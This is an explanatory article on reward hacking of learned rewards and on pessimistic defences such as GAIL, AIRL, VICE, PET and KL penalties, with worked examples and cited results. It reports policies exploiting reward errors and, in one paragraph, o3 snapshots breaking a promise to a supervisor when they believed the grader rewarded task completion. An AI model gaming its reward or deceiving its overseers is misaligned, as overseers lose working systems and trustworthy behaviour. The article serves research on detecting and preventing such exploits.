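# Penalising a policy's own visited states to guard against exploitation of a learned reward

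## How a learned reward is exploited, and what the penalty does

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number called the reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. For a robot, the state may be a camera image and the action a movement of the arm. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes language models in the same terms. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new state is the text with that token added. Since the reward usually arrives only when the response is complete, it is often simplest to treat a whole response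 as one state. The states that the current policy produces are its visited states.

The rules of a board game supply the reward, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so designers fit a reward function to demonstrations, examples of success, or human judgements about which of two answers is better. This learned reward, called a reward model in language-model work, approximates the true reward, meaning what the designers want. In the standard recipe for language models, people compare pairs of responses, and the designers fit the reward r so that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 equals σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If response 1 scores two points higher, this probability is about 88%. The designers then freeze the learned reward and train the policy against it.

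Data of this kind cover a small part of what a policy can do. Everywhere else the learned reward is extrapolated, and some of the extrapolated values are too high. Behaviour with a high learned reward but a low true reward is an exploit, and researchers call pursuing it reward hacking or over-optimisation. One family of defences lowers the learned reward on the states the policy visits, or on states unlike the data. These defences can also penalise good behaviour that is missing from the data.

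### Why optimisation finds the overestimates

The learned reward of a state s is r(s) = u(s) + e(s), where u(s) is the true reward and e(s) is the error. The learned reward looks sound if the errors average to zero over the training data, but policy training samples the errors unevenly. It favours states where r(s) is high, which can happen because the true reward is high or because the error is large and positive. The policy stops visiting states with a large negative error.

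If a hundred responses are equally good and the errors in their learned rewards follow a normal distribution, the response with the highest learned reward has an average error of about 2.5 standard deviations. Searching more responses increases this error, to about 3.2 standard deviations for a thousand.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that training changes the policy so that it produces outputs that were rare or absent in the reward model's data. The reward model may score these outputs inaccurately even if it was accurate on the old distribution. The usual symptoms are repetition, padding and exaggerated style.

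Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in 2023, using a stronger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the learned reward can keep rising while true preference levels off or falls. A survey from April 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, finds this pattern consistent across later training methods and model sizes. In one case described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had come to score apologies highly, the policy apologised persistently, and training collapsed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to their effect on the growth of true reward, so the number of errors is a poor measure of the danger.

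The clearest current case comes from robotics. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but also raised the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the reward came instead from the simulator's own record of task completion, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6, a change within the margin of error. On a physical arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

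Robometer scored wrong-drawer runs almost as high as successes, with means of 0.61 and 0.64. The mean over all runs was 0.32, because most failures achieved little and scored low. Training moved the policy away from low-scoring behaviour, so successes and wrong-drawer runs both became more common. An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this problem, because Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer run, the figure was 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

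A study of language models suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen a policy's tendency to aim at the score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies read about a grader that rewards finishing the task, others about a grader that rewards honesty. The copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Copies of a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if they had read that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they had read that it rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. These snapshots had no safety training, and the test measures sensitivity to beliefs about the grader, not exploitation of a particular error.

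### The general objective

One response is to change how the designers fit the reward, so that it becomes sceptical of whatever the policy is currently doing. A general form of the idea is:

choose r to minimise [mean r on visited states − mean r on reference data] + β × [error of r on labelled data], while the policy maximises mean r.

Reference data are the demonstrations, success examples or recorded responses that the method compares the policy against. Labelled data are the states or pairs that someone has judged, and β sets how much those judgements count. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) applies this form to language models in a method called PET.

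The bracket on the left is easier to understand state by state. Let p(s) be the share of the policy's visits that go to state s, and q(s) the share of the reference data that s makes up. Then

mean r on visited states − mean r on reference data = Σ [p(s) − q(s)] × r(s),

with the sum running over all states. Ho and Ermon derived a sum of this kind in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), with costs in place of rewards. Their frequencies count pairs of state and action and give later steps less weight, and they call the full list of frequencies the policy's occupancy measure.

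If a state makes up 30% of both the policy's visits and the reference data, minimising the sum pushes its reward down and up with equal strength, 0.30, and the pushes cancel. If the state makes up 30% of the visits but 5% of the data, a net downward push of 0.25 remains. If those shares are reversed, the net push is upward. The sum does not include the true reward u, so the penalty applies to whatever the policy does more often than the reference data, whether that behaviour is worse or better.

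Only the labelled data counteracts the penalty. When β is very large, the result is close to the ordinary fitted reward. When β is zero, the labels have no effect, and the policy can do no better than copy the reference behaviour. Between these extremes the reward is pessimistic, meaning that it scores the policy's behaviour low, within the limits set by the labels. Labels have little effect on states far from any labelled example, so the reward there falls until something else stops it, such as a limit on its range or the tendency of a neural network to give similar states similar scores. Xu and colleagues warn that too much pessimism makes the method underrate good policies and exclude them.

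### A worked example

Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states. State A is a decent solution, shown in the demonstrations. In state B, the agent exploits the learned reward. State C is a better solution than A, but no demonstrator used it.

| State | In the reference data? | True reward | Learned reward | Learned reward after a flat penalty of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
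| B | no | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | no | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |

Without a penalty, the policy picks B and earns a true reward of 0. With a flat penalty of 2.5 on the two states outside the data, it picks A and earns 1. This penalty removes the exploit but also rules out C, the better solution. No flat penalty can make the policy pick C, because deducting the same amount from B and C leaves B one point ahead. The policy picks B if the penalty is below 2 and A if it is above 2.

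The general objective leads to the same result in more steps. Suppose labels hold the reward of A at 1. The policy starts at B, so the reward of B falls. Once it drops below C's reward of 2, the policy moves to C, and the reward of C starts to fall. B and C then alternate as the state with the highest reward, each losing reward while the policy visits it, until both are below 1. The policy then settles on A. Its visits now match the data, so the upward and downward pushes on the reward cancel, and nothing raises the reward of C again.

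To do better, the designers need information that separates B from C. A single judgement that C is worth 2 would supply it, provided β is large enough for the label to hold. Knowledge about the task can also supply it, and Luo and colleagues tried two rules based on such knowledge with the drawer robot. The first set the reward to zero whenever the robot moved an object that the instruction did not name. It failed because successful runs also nudged the other drawers and lost their reward. The second put the unnamed objects back in their starting positions inside the simulator after each run and scored newly rendered images. The mean score of wrong-drawer runs fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while that of successful runs fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9. The method needs a simulator that can reset individual objects,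 which a robot trained directly in a real kitchen does not have.

### What the penalty targets, and where it applies

Some methods penalise every state the policy visits, treating each as an example of failure (an on-policy negative) without anyone judging it. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier is trained to tell demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, and its output becomes the reward. This approach needs no theory of what an exploit looks like, but its labels become less accurate as the policy improves, because more of the states labelled as failures are actually successes (false negatives). *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) describes how the classifier can come to rely on irrelevant differences between images from the demonstrations and images from the policy, and give every state a low reward.

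A narrower penalty applies only to out-of-distribution states, those unlike the data the designers used to fit the reward. Unfamiliar states lose some or all of their reward and familiar states keep all of theirs, regardless of how often the policy visits them. In the example, this penalty still treats B and C alike.

Penalising uncertainty can sometimes distinguish states with a high true reward from states whose reward is overestimated. The method replaces the learned reward r(s) with r(s) − λ × v(s), where v(s) measures how uncertain the reward estimate is and λ sets the caution. One measure of uncertainty is the disagreement among several reward models fitted to the same data. If states A, B and C have learned rewards of 1, 3 and 2, the policy picks B without a penalty, even if B's reward is an overestimate. If v is 0 for A, 2 for B and 0.5 for C, and λ is 1, the scores become 1, 1 and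 1.5, and the policy picks C. This works only if the models disagree about B. If they all make the same mistake there, v is small and the policy can still exploit it.

The penalty can be applied to either the reward or the value. The reward scores a single state, while the value of a state or action is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, usually with later rewards discounted. Lowering the reward at one state also lowers the value of every route that leads to it. Lowering the value directly also guards against errors in estimating the value itself. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without new trials, the recorded rewards may be correct, but the value of an action that nobody tried is still a guess. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) lowers the values of actions the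 policy would take and raises the values of actions in the data, so here too the two adjustments cancel where the policy and the data agree.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee for the value version. Their data term is the gap between the value of an action and the recorded reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Assuming that the learner's set of candidate value functions contains the true ones, they proved that the resulting pessimistic score never exceeds the policy's true advantage over the data-collecting policy, up to a fixed scale, and that the data-collecting policy scores zero. A policy that maximises the score is therefore at least as good as the data-collecting policy, whatever the value of β. In the example, this guarantees a result at least as good as A, but not C, which the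 data do not cover.

### How a KL penalty differs

The most common safeguard in language-model training constrains the policy and leaves the learned reward unchanged. The policy maximises mean r − τ × KL, where r is the learned reward, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's choices have drifted from those of a starting policy, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by exp(r/τ), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

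Suppose the starting policy in the example chooses A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each. The formula gives these results:

| KL price τ | A | B | C | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting policy | 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 64% | 26% | 10% | 1.62 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 68% | 9% | 2.46 | 0.41 |

At first B and C both become more common, because both score above the starting average of 1.15. The drawer robot's successes and wrong-drawer runs rose together in the same way. As the penalty weight falls, B comes to dominate. A high penalty weight slows the shift towards the exploit, B, but B still has the highest learned reward. Luo and colleagues likewise found that wrong-drawer openings increased with KL distance during training, at every checkpoint they examined.

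The KL penalty is also a crude measure of danger, because it depends only on how far the policy drifts. A policy can drift a long way without harm, or reach an exploit after drifting a short way. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show how little protection the penalty can give with an example of three responses, a, b and c, and a single human judgement that a is better than b. The example uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and has a KL penalty built into its derivation. Its loss is smallest when the probability of b is zero, however the policy divides the rest between a and c. The policy can therefore give half of the probability to c, which is the worst of the three and was not in the comparison. Their remedy adds a term that raises the probability of a, the preferred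 response. They derived that term from a pessimistic objective for the reward, so in this case penalising the reward amounts to training the policy to imitate the data.

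## Generative adversarial imitation learning: a reward that falls wherever the policy differs from the expert

Setting β to zero in the general objective removes the labelled data and leaves only the comparison between visited states and reference data. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, works this way. It is meant for cases where designers have recordings of an expert performing a task but have no reward function or labels and cannot ask the expert for more data.

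The simplest use of such recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. When the policy acts, small errors carry it into states the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse, so the errors compound. GAIL instead lets the policy act during training and uses a discriminator to estimate the probability D that each state-action pair came from the expert.

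### The training loop

Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the pairs of state and action it produces.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, so that D rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the policy's.
3. Turn the updated D into a reward for each of the policy's pairs, and improve the policy with a small reinforcement-learning step. Ho and Ermon limited the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one, so that a noisy reward could not move the policy far.

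In step 2 the discriminator maximises

mean of log D on expert pairs + mean of log(1 − D) on policy pairs.

Papers differ on whether expert or policy pairs get the label 1. Here D is the probability that the expert produced the pair, as in recent work such as *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026). Ho and Ermon used the opposite labels, so their cost log D becomes the reward −log(1 − D) in this convention.

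The best discriminator has a simple formula. Let p be the frequency of a pair in the policy's behaviour and q its frequency in the expert's. The pair contributes q log D + p log(1 − D) to the total. The slope of this expression, q/D − p/(1 − D), is zero when

D = q / (q + p).

Two rewards are in common use. GAIL uses −log(1 − D), which equals log(1 + q/p) when the discriminator is optimal. The AIRL method, from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), uses log D − log(1 − D), which equals log(q/p) under the same condition. The table gives both rewards for four cases, where "state" means a state-action pair.

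| State | Expert visits | Policy visits | D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matched | 5% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| overused | 0.1% | 20% | 0.005 | 0.005 | −5.3 |
| underused | 20% | 0.1% | 0.995 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| new to the expert | 0% | 5% | 0 | 0 | minus infinity |

The policy receives almost nothing in the overused state under the first reward and a large penalty under the second. If it cuts its visits there from 20% to 0.1%, D returns to 1/2 and the reward to its level for a matched state. When the policy matches the expert everywhere, D is 1/2 everywhere and every state gives the same reward.

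Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using experts they trained on the true reward. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the humanoid walking task, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never passed 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target.

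### Why a moving reward is harder to exploit

The errors in a frozen reward don't change, so training can keep pushing the policy towards them. In GAIL, an error stops being rewarded once the policy relies on it. Suppose the discriminator wrongly gives a high score to an odd posture. The policy adopts the posture more often, so p rises while q stays near zero, and the discriminator's next updates lower the score.

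Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared a frozen reward with one updated during training. They trained small language models to imitate a teacher, GPT-5-Chat, using only its written answers. Their discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer to a prompt higher than the small model's. In one version, they trained the discriminator on the small model's answers, froze it, and then trained the model against it. After about 300 steps, the model was exploiting the score with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, quite unlike the teacher's. When they kept updating the discriminator alongside the model, training ran for thousands of steps with no sign of reward hacking. However, they chose which saved version to report only from those with an acceptable answer length, so they did not rely on the discriminator alone to control length.

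The protection also depends on the discriminator recognising failures that the policy has stopped producing. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that shifts from inventing facts to refusing unhelpfully. If the discriminator trains only on the latest answers, it gets little training on invented facts, and the model may start producing them again. Ma and colleagues therefore filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from recent steps. Under each of three judge models, average scores were 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher than with the method of Ye and colleagues. In one training run of 748 updates, the discriminator did worse than chance once instead of six times. The gains are consistent but small, and the judges scored general answer quality, not whether particular failures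 returned.

### Exploits and inventions get the same score

If the expert never visited a state, q is zero and so is D, however valuable the state is. Suppose the demonstrations show a robot opening the middle drawer by its handle. D is then 0 both when the policy opens the wrong drawer and when it opens the middle drawer by gripping its edge. The discriminator's labels record who produced each state, not whether the result was good, so the discriminator cannot distinguish a useful new method from an exploit.

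The reward can penalise even the expert's own habits. Ho and Ermon pointed out that a finite set of recordings omits most of the states in a large environment, so a policy that had to match the recordings exactly could never visit those states. Neural networks tend to score similar states alike, so both new solutions and exploits still earn some reward if they resemble the demonstrations. Researchers have since used BabyAI, a simulated grid world, to measure the harm from penalising unlabelled successes.

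### Discriminators that rely on irrelevant features

The discriminator can become less useful as the policy improves. Early in training on a block-lifting task, the expert's images show a lifted block and the policy's do not, so the discriminator can tell them apart by the block's position. Once the policy lifts the block too, the discriminator can only become more accurate by using other differences, such as the colour of the gripper or the position of an unrelated object. Rewards based on those differences don't help the policy learn the task.

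Żołna, Reed and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), using simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. In the lifting task, each attempt lasted 200 steps, and the arm earned a point for each step with the red block in the air. An improved version of GAIL scored about 165, but about 30 when the researchers added two blocks irrelevant to the task.

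The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of the 100 demonstrations. It scored those demonstrations close to 1, but it scored 25 new demonstrations produced by the same method below 0.5, as if the policy had produced them. When the researchers started the policy's training episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the policy from the demonstrations, and the policy performed much better.

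The proposed remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode, which show almost no task behaviour. If the discriminator can distinguish the expert's opening frames from the policy's, it must be using something irrelevant to the task, so training discourages it from distinguishing them. With the extra blocks present, TRAIL scored about 180, but only about 10 without random changes to the images, such as cropping and altered brightness.

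Both TRAIL and the improved GAIL also stop the policy's episodes early. An episode ends once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten consecutive steps, so few successful states enter the training data as examples of non-expert behaviour. This reduces false negatives without manual labelling. Early stopping alone was not enough when the extra blocks were present, as the score of 30 shows.

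### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Some exploits come from the formula that turns the discriminator's output, D, into a reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traced them to standard implementations giving zero reward after an episode ends. Since −log(1 − D) is never negative, the policy gains by prolonging the episode. The reward log D is never positive, so the policy gains by ending the episode quickly. The AIRL reward, log D − log(1 − D), can have either sign. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily recognises the policy's behaviour, so most rewards are negative and the policy again gains by ending the episode quickly.

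Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first case with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. Against this policy, the best discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal and D = 0 for the step back. If each later reward is discounted by a further 1%, the GAIL rewards add up to 1.78 on the expert's route and 2.44 on the detour. The step back has zero reward, but it lets the policy collect the reward for going from 1 to 2 twice. Retraining the discriminator against this policy does not remove the exploit, because these values of D already account for the detour.

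The bias can also make imitation look more successful than it is. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, the researchers fixed D at 0.5 for every state and used no demonstrations. The robot still scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved, because every step earned a positive reward. On tasks where a simulated arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same reward formula failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

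Their solution adds an artificial state after every episode and lets the discriminator learn a reward for it. If the expert's episodes end early, reaching this state becomes valuable. With this change, the policy quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) searches for a reward formula by using a language model to propose new functions of the discriminator's output that make training more stable.

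### Training that does not settle

The argument that GAIL resists exploitation depends on training eventually reaching the point where the policy matches the expert and D is 1/2. In practice, performance often swings up and down. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) models training with differential equations and proves that this point is not an equilibrium when the objective includes an entropy bonus, a reward for varied actions. At a perfect match, the discriminator rewards all actions equally, so only the bonus still affects the policy, making it act more randomly than the expert.

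Without the bonus, a policy that matches the expert perfectly is an equilibrium. Ho and Ermon used the bonus on only one of their nine tasks, so the proof cannot explain every swing in GAIL training. Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not move towards it.

C-GAIL adds a penalty of (k/2)(D − 1/2)² to the discriminator's objective, which pulls the discriminator's output D towards 1/2. On a simulated four-legged robot, the mean return was 2,087 for GAIL (standard deviation 187), 2,411 for C-GAIL (standard deviation 21) and 2,408 for the expert. C-GAIL also had a higher mean than GAIL on the other four tasks in the comparison. The proof of stability covers a simplified setting with one step per episode and also requires a correction to the policy. The practical method leaves out this correction because it depends on the unknown expert policy, so it has no stability guarantee.

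Pulling D towards 1/2 also weakens the penalty on overused states. For the state in the table with 0.1% of expert visits and 20% of policy visits, the best D rises from 0.005 to about 0.01 when k is 1. When k is 10, the largest value the researchers tried, D is about 0.35. GAIL's reward for the state is then 0.43, compared with 0.69 for a matched state, so steadying training this way can leave much of the reward for an exploit in place.

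### Doing better than the expert

With β at zero, exact imitation can at best equal the expert, but Żołna and colleagues reported better-than-expert results on block lifting. Early stopping probably helped by keeping most successful states out of the negative data. A lifted block therefore kept its high reward, and the policy could gain by lifting it sooner than the human demonstrators had.

The evidence from language models is weaker. The largest model that Ye and colleagues trained scored 52.1 on their main test, compared with 51.7 for its teacher, with GPT-4o as the judge. Before training, the model had already scored 50.0 on that test and was slightly ahead of the teacher on one of the other three. Scores this close make it hard to tell imitation from improvement.

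AIRL takes another route, which is to recover a reward that designers can use elsewhere. GAIL's discriminator is no use for this, because at a perfect match its output is the same for every state. Fu and colleagues gave the discriminator a fixed structure:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is a learned function. At the match, f equals log π(a|s), so D is 1/2 but f still carries information about which actions the expert prefers. The method then splits f into a reward g for the current state and a term for the change in long-term value between one state and the next. If the true reward depends only on the state and actions have predictable results, g recovers the true reward up to a constant.

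Designers can then train a new policy on g in a changed environment, where copying the expert's actions would fail. Fu and colleagues found that AIRL far outperformed GAIL in such transfers and roughly matched it without them. In the later C-GAIL comparison, which did not involve transfer, AIRL scored below GAIL on all five tasks. The theory also assumes that the expert acts optimally. Once designers freeze g and optimise it in a new setting, they lose the protection that came from updating the discriminator, because any error in g stays in place.

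### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended adversarial imitation from simulated bodies to large pretrained models. In robotics, *TAD* (2026) applies it to policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and warns that discriminator accuracy and task success can diverge. The method is attractive for language models because many tasks have good example answers but no program to check new ones.

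Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used such examples to train models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One model acts as both the policy and the critic, which replaces the discriminator. Their first critic judged answers one at a time. As the policy approached the expert, the critic could only guess, so its rewards became noisy and training unstable. They then had the critic compare the policy's answer with the expert's, with the option of a tie, and kept old answers in its training data. Compared with other methods that use no answer checker, accuracy was 13.7 percentage points higher on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2 points higher on mathematics problems. In poetry writing, a judge preferred the model's poem to the expert's 19.1 points more often.

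A reliable check on the answer is still better when one is available. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) notes that the accuracy Cai and colleagues reported is still lower than that of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

Changing how researchers label the training data addresses false negatives most directly. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that labelling all expert text positive and all policy text negative teaches the discriminator to recognise style instead of sound reasoning. Its method labels the policy's reasoning positive whenever the final answer matches the expert's. The negative examples are reasoning that led to a different answer and expert reasoning that the researchers deliberately corrupted. New reasoning that reaches the expert's answer can therefore earn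 a high reward, which it would not under ordinary GAIL. Matching the expert's answer is a weak test of reasoning, since faulty reasoning can reach the right answer by luck. And if the expert is wrong, a policy that finds the correct answer still receives a negative label.

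## VICE: adding a robot's visited states to the failures of its success classifier

GAIL needs recordings of an expert performing the whole task. For many robot tasks, it is easier to supply pictures of the finished job, such as a mug on its coaster. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which learns a reward from such examples of success. The robot finds out by trial and error how to reach the result shown.

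### A success classifier as the reward

The simplest way to use success examples is to train a classifier once. The designers collect examples of success and failure, and fit a neural network that estimates the probability p that a state is a success. They then freeze the network and train the policy to maximise a reward of log p, which is about −4.6 when p is 1% and −0.1 when p is 90%.

The classifier's weak point is its examples of failure, which often come from a robot moving at random. A randomly moving arm rarely reaches the coaster, with or without the mug, so a classifier trained on these failures may learn that an arm near the coaster means success and ignore the mug. The policy can then collect the reward by moving the arm to the coaster without the mug. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), designers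 could rule out such exploits in advance only by collecting failures from the entire state space.

### The VICE loop

VICE keeps the success examples and gathers the failures during training:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions it produces.
2. Label all of them negative, whatever they achieved.
3. Retrain the classifier to separate the success examples from the negatives.
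4. Improve the policy with the updated reward, then return to step 1.

As with GAIL's discriminator, an exploit stops scoring well once the policy relies on it. If the policy starts moving the arm to an empty coaster, images of empty coasters accumulate in the negative set, and the classifier has to start using the mug's position to recognise success.

The loop also labels real successes as negatives, but this does limited damage when they resemble the success examples. Suppose each training batch is half success examples and half visited states, and all successes look alike. If a tenth of the visited states are successes, the best classifier scores successes at 0.91. If every visited state is a success, the score is 0.5, as in GAIL when the policy matches the expert. This floor of 0.5 doesn't apply to a success that looks unlike all the examples, so its score falls towards zero.

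### Why the negatives should come from the policy

Fu and colleagues derived the loop by fitting a probability model to the success examples. Leaving actions aside, the model gives each state a weight, and the probability of a state is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Fitting the model means making the success examples as probable as possible. This raises the weights of the examples and lowers the weights of whatever else the model considers probable. The push on the logarithm of each weight equals

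share of the success examples − share under the model.

Suppose every success example shows the goal, and the model gives the goal a weight of 1, an exploit a weight of 3, and all other states together a weight of 1. The model's shares are then 20%, 60% and 20%, and the pushes are +0.8 for the goal, −0.6 for the exploit and −0.2 for the rest. The exploit gets the largest downward push because it has the largest share but appears in none of the success examples.

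To estimate these pushes, the designers must sample states from the model, so that 60% of the sample shows the exploit. If they instead sample from a random policy that reaches the exploit once in a thousand states, the estimated push is only −0.001 and the exploit keeps nearly all of its weight.

Drawing images directly from such a model is difficult, so VICE trains the policy to do it. The policy's objective combines the learned reward with a bonus for varied actions, and a policy that maximises this objective visits states about as often as the model predicts. Its visited states can then serve as the sample, and the derivation does not require them to be failures.

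The match is only approximate. In practice the policy takes one small step per round and lags behind the changing reward. VICE also uses the AIRL discriminator, which accounts for how likely the policy is to take an action in a state but not how often the policy reaches that state. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the negatives are therefore a biased sample.

### Results in simulation

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks. A point had to find its way through a maze, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away, and a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a target. The maze and pushing tasks used camera images. The researchers supplied 1,000 success examples for the maze task, 500 for the ant task and 10,000 for the pushing task.

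The table compares VICE with a fixed classifier and with a true binary reward, which is 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. It gives the mean final distance to the goal over five trials, with the spread in brackets, and lower is better. The VICE figures are for the "ALL" version, which requires the policy to be in a success state at every step, whereas the "ANY" version requires success at least once.

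| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant | 2.71 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Pusher | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

VICE clearly beat the fixed classifier on the ant and pusher tasks. With the fixed classifier, the ant ended up almost as far from the goal as it had started. In the maze, the results varied too much for five trials to distinguish the two methods.

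VICE did better than the true binary reward on the pusher and had a better mean on the ant, though the spread there is wide. The binary reward has no errors to exploit, so part of VICE's advantage is unrelated to exploits. It probably arises because the classifier's score can rise gradually as the robot approaches the goal region, while the binary reward gives no guidance until the robot gets there. On the pusher, VICE performed about as well as a hand-designed reward based on the distances between the arm, cylinder and target.

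The comparison with the fixed classifier is also limited because that classifier's negatives came from a random policy, so it had seen few of the states that a trained policy reaches. It may have given high scores to failures, which the policy then exploited, or it may have given no useful direction in unfamiliar states. Final distance does not show which happened. A better test would be to train a classifier on the states of a competent policy, freeze it, and compare it with one that keeps updating.

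### Asking a person about selected states

The designers can ask a person about a few of the visited states instead of labelling them all negative. In Singh and colleagues' RAQ method, the robot shows the user one image at fixed intervals and asks whether it shows success. The answer goes into the classifier's training data.

RAQ picks the image recorded since the last query that the classifier rates most likely to be a success. Picking the image the classifier was least certain about, a common rule in machine learning, worked less well. The errors that a policy can exploit are failures with high scores, which RAQ's rule targets.

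The researchers also combined the queries with VICE in a method called VICE-RAQ. A "yes" adds the state to the success examples, while a "no" changes nothing because the state already counts as negative. The automatic labels suppress exploits, and the person's answers restore successes that those labels would penalise.

Singh and colleagues tested the methods on a physical robot arm that received only camera images, using 80 success examples per task. Training took between 90 minutes and 4 hours. The original VICE trained only on fresh experience and would have needed far more practice, so they changed it to reuse old experience as well. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

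| Task | Queries with RAQ | Fixed classifier | VICE | RAQ | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

In each task, the person judged less than half a percent of the robot's states. VICE's failure at pushing shows how much it depends on its success examples, since it had only 80 here, compared with 10,000 in the simulated pushing task. The zeros for VICE and RAQ may also be partly due to luck. When the researchers ran each method five times in simulation, both succeeded in some runs and failed in others, while VICE-RAQ was more consistent.

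The bookshelf had more than one empty slot, and the success examples showed books in different ones. The trained robot usually chose the nearest slot. If the examples had shown only one slot, VICE would have labelled books in the others as failures, and only a person's "yes" could have corrected this.

### Practice without supervision

In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) used VICE to let a physical robot arm practise largely unattended for 10 to 30 hours per task. One policy performed the task and another undid it, so a person had to reset the scene only about once an hour. The researchers recorded 50 demonstrations of doing each task and 50 of undoing it. They used the last few states of each demonstration of doing the task as the success examples.

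They preferred VICE to GAIL because GAIL also rewards the robot for copying the expert's actions. A person steering the arm by remote control moves differently from a neural network, which reacts with a delay, so the expert's actions may be wrong for the robot. VICE lets the robot choose other actions as long as it ends up in similar states.

To keep the classifier from giving every visited state a score near zero early in training, Sharma and colleagues updated it less often than the policy, altered its training images at random and limited how sharply its output could change.

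The table compares the resulting policies with behavioural cloning from the same demonstrations, over 50 trials per task.

| Task | Behavioural cloning | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cube, familiar starting positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasp a cube, new starting positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hang a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Cover a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Insert a peg | 4% | 52% |

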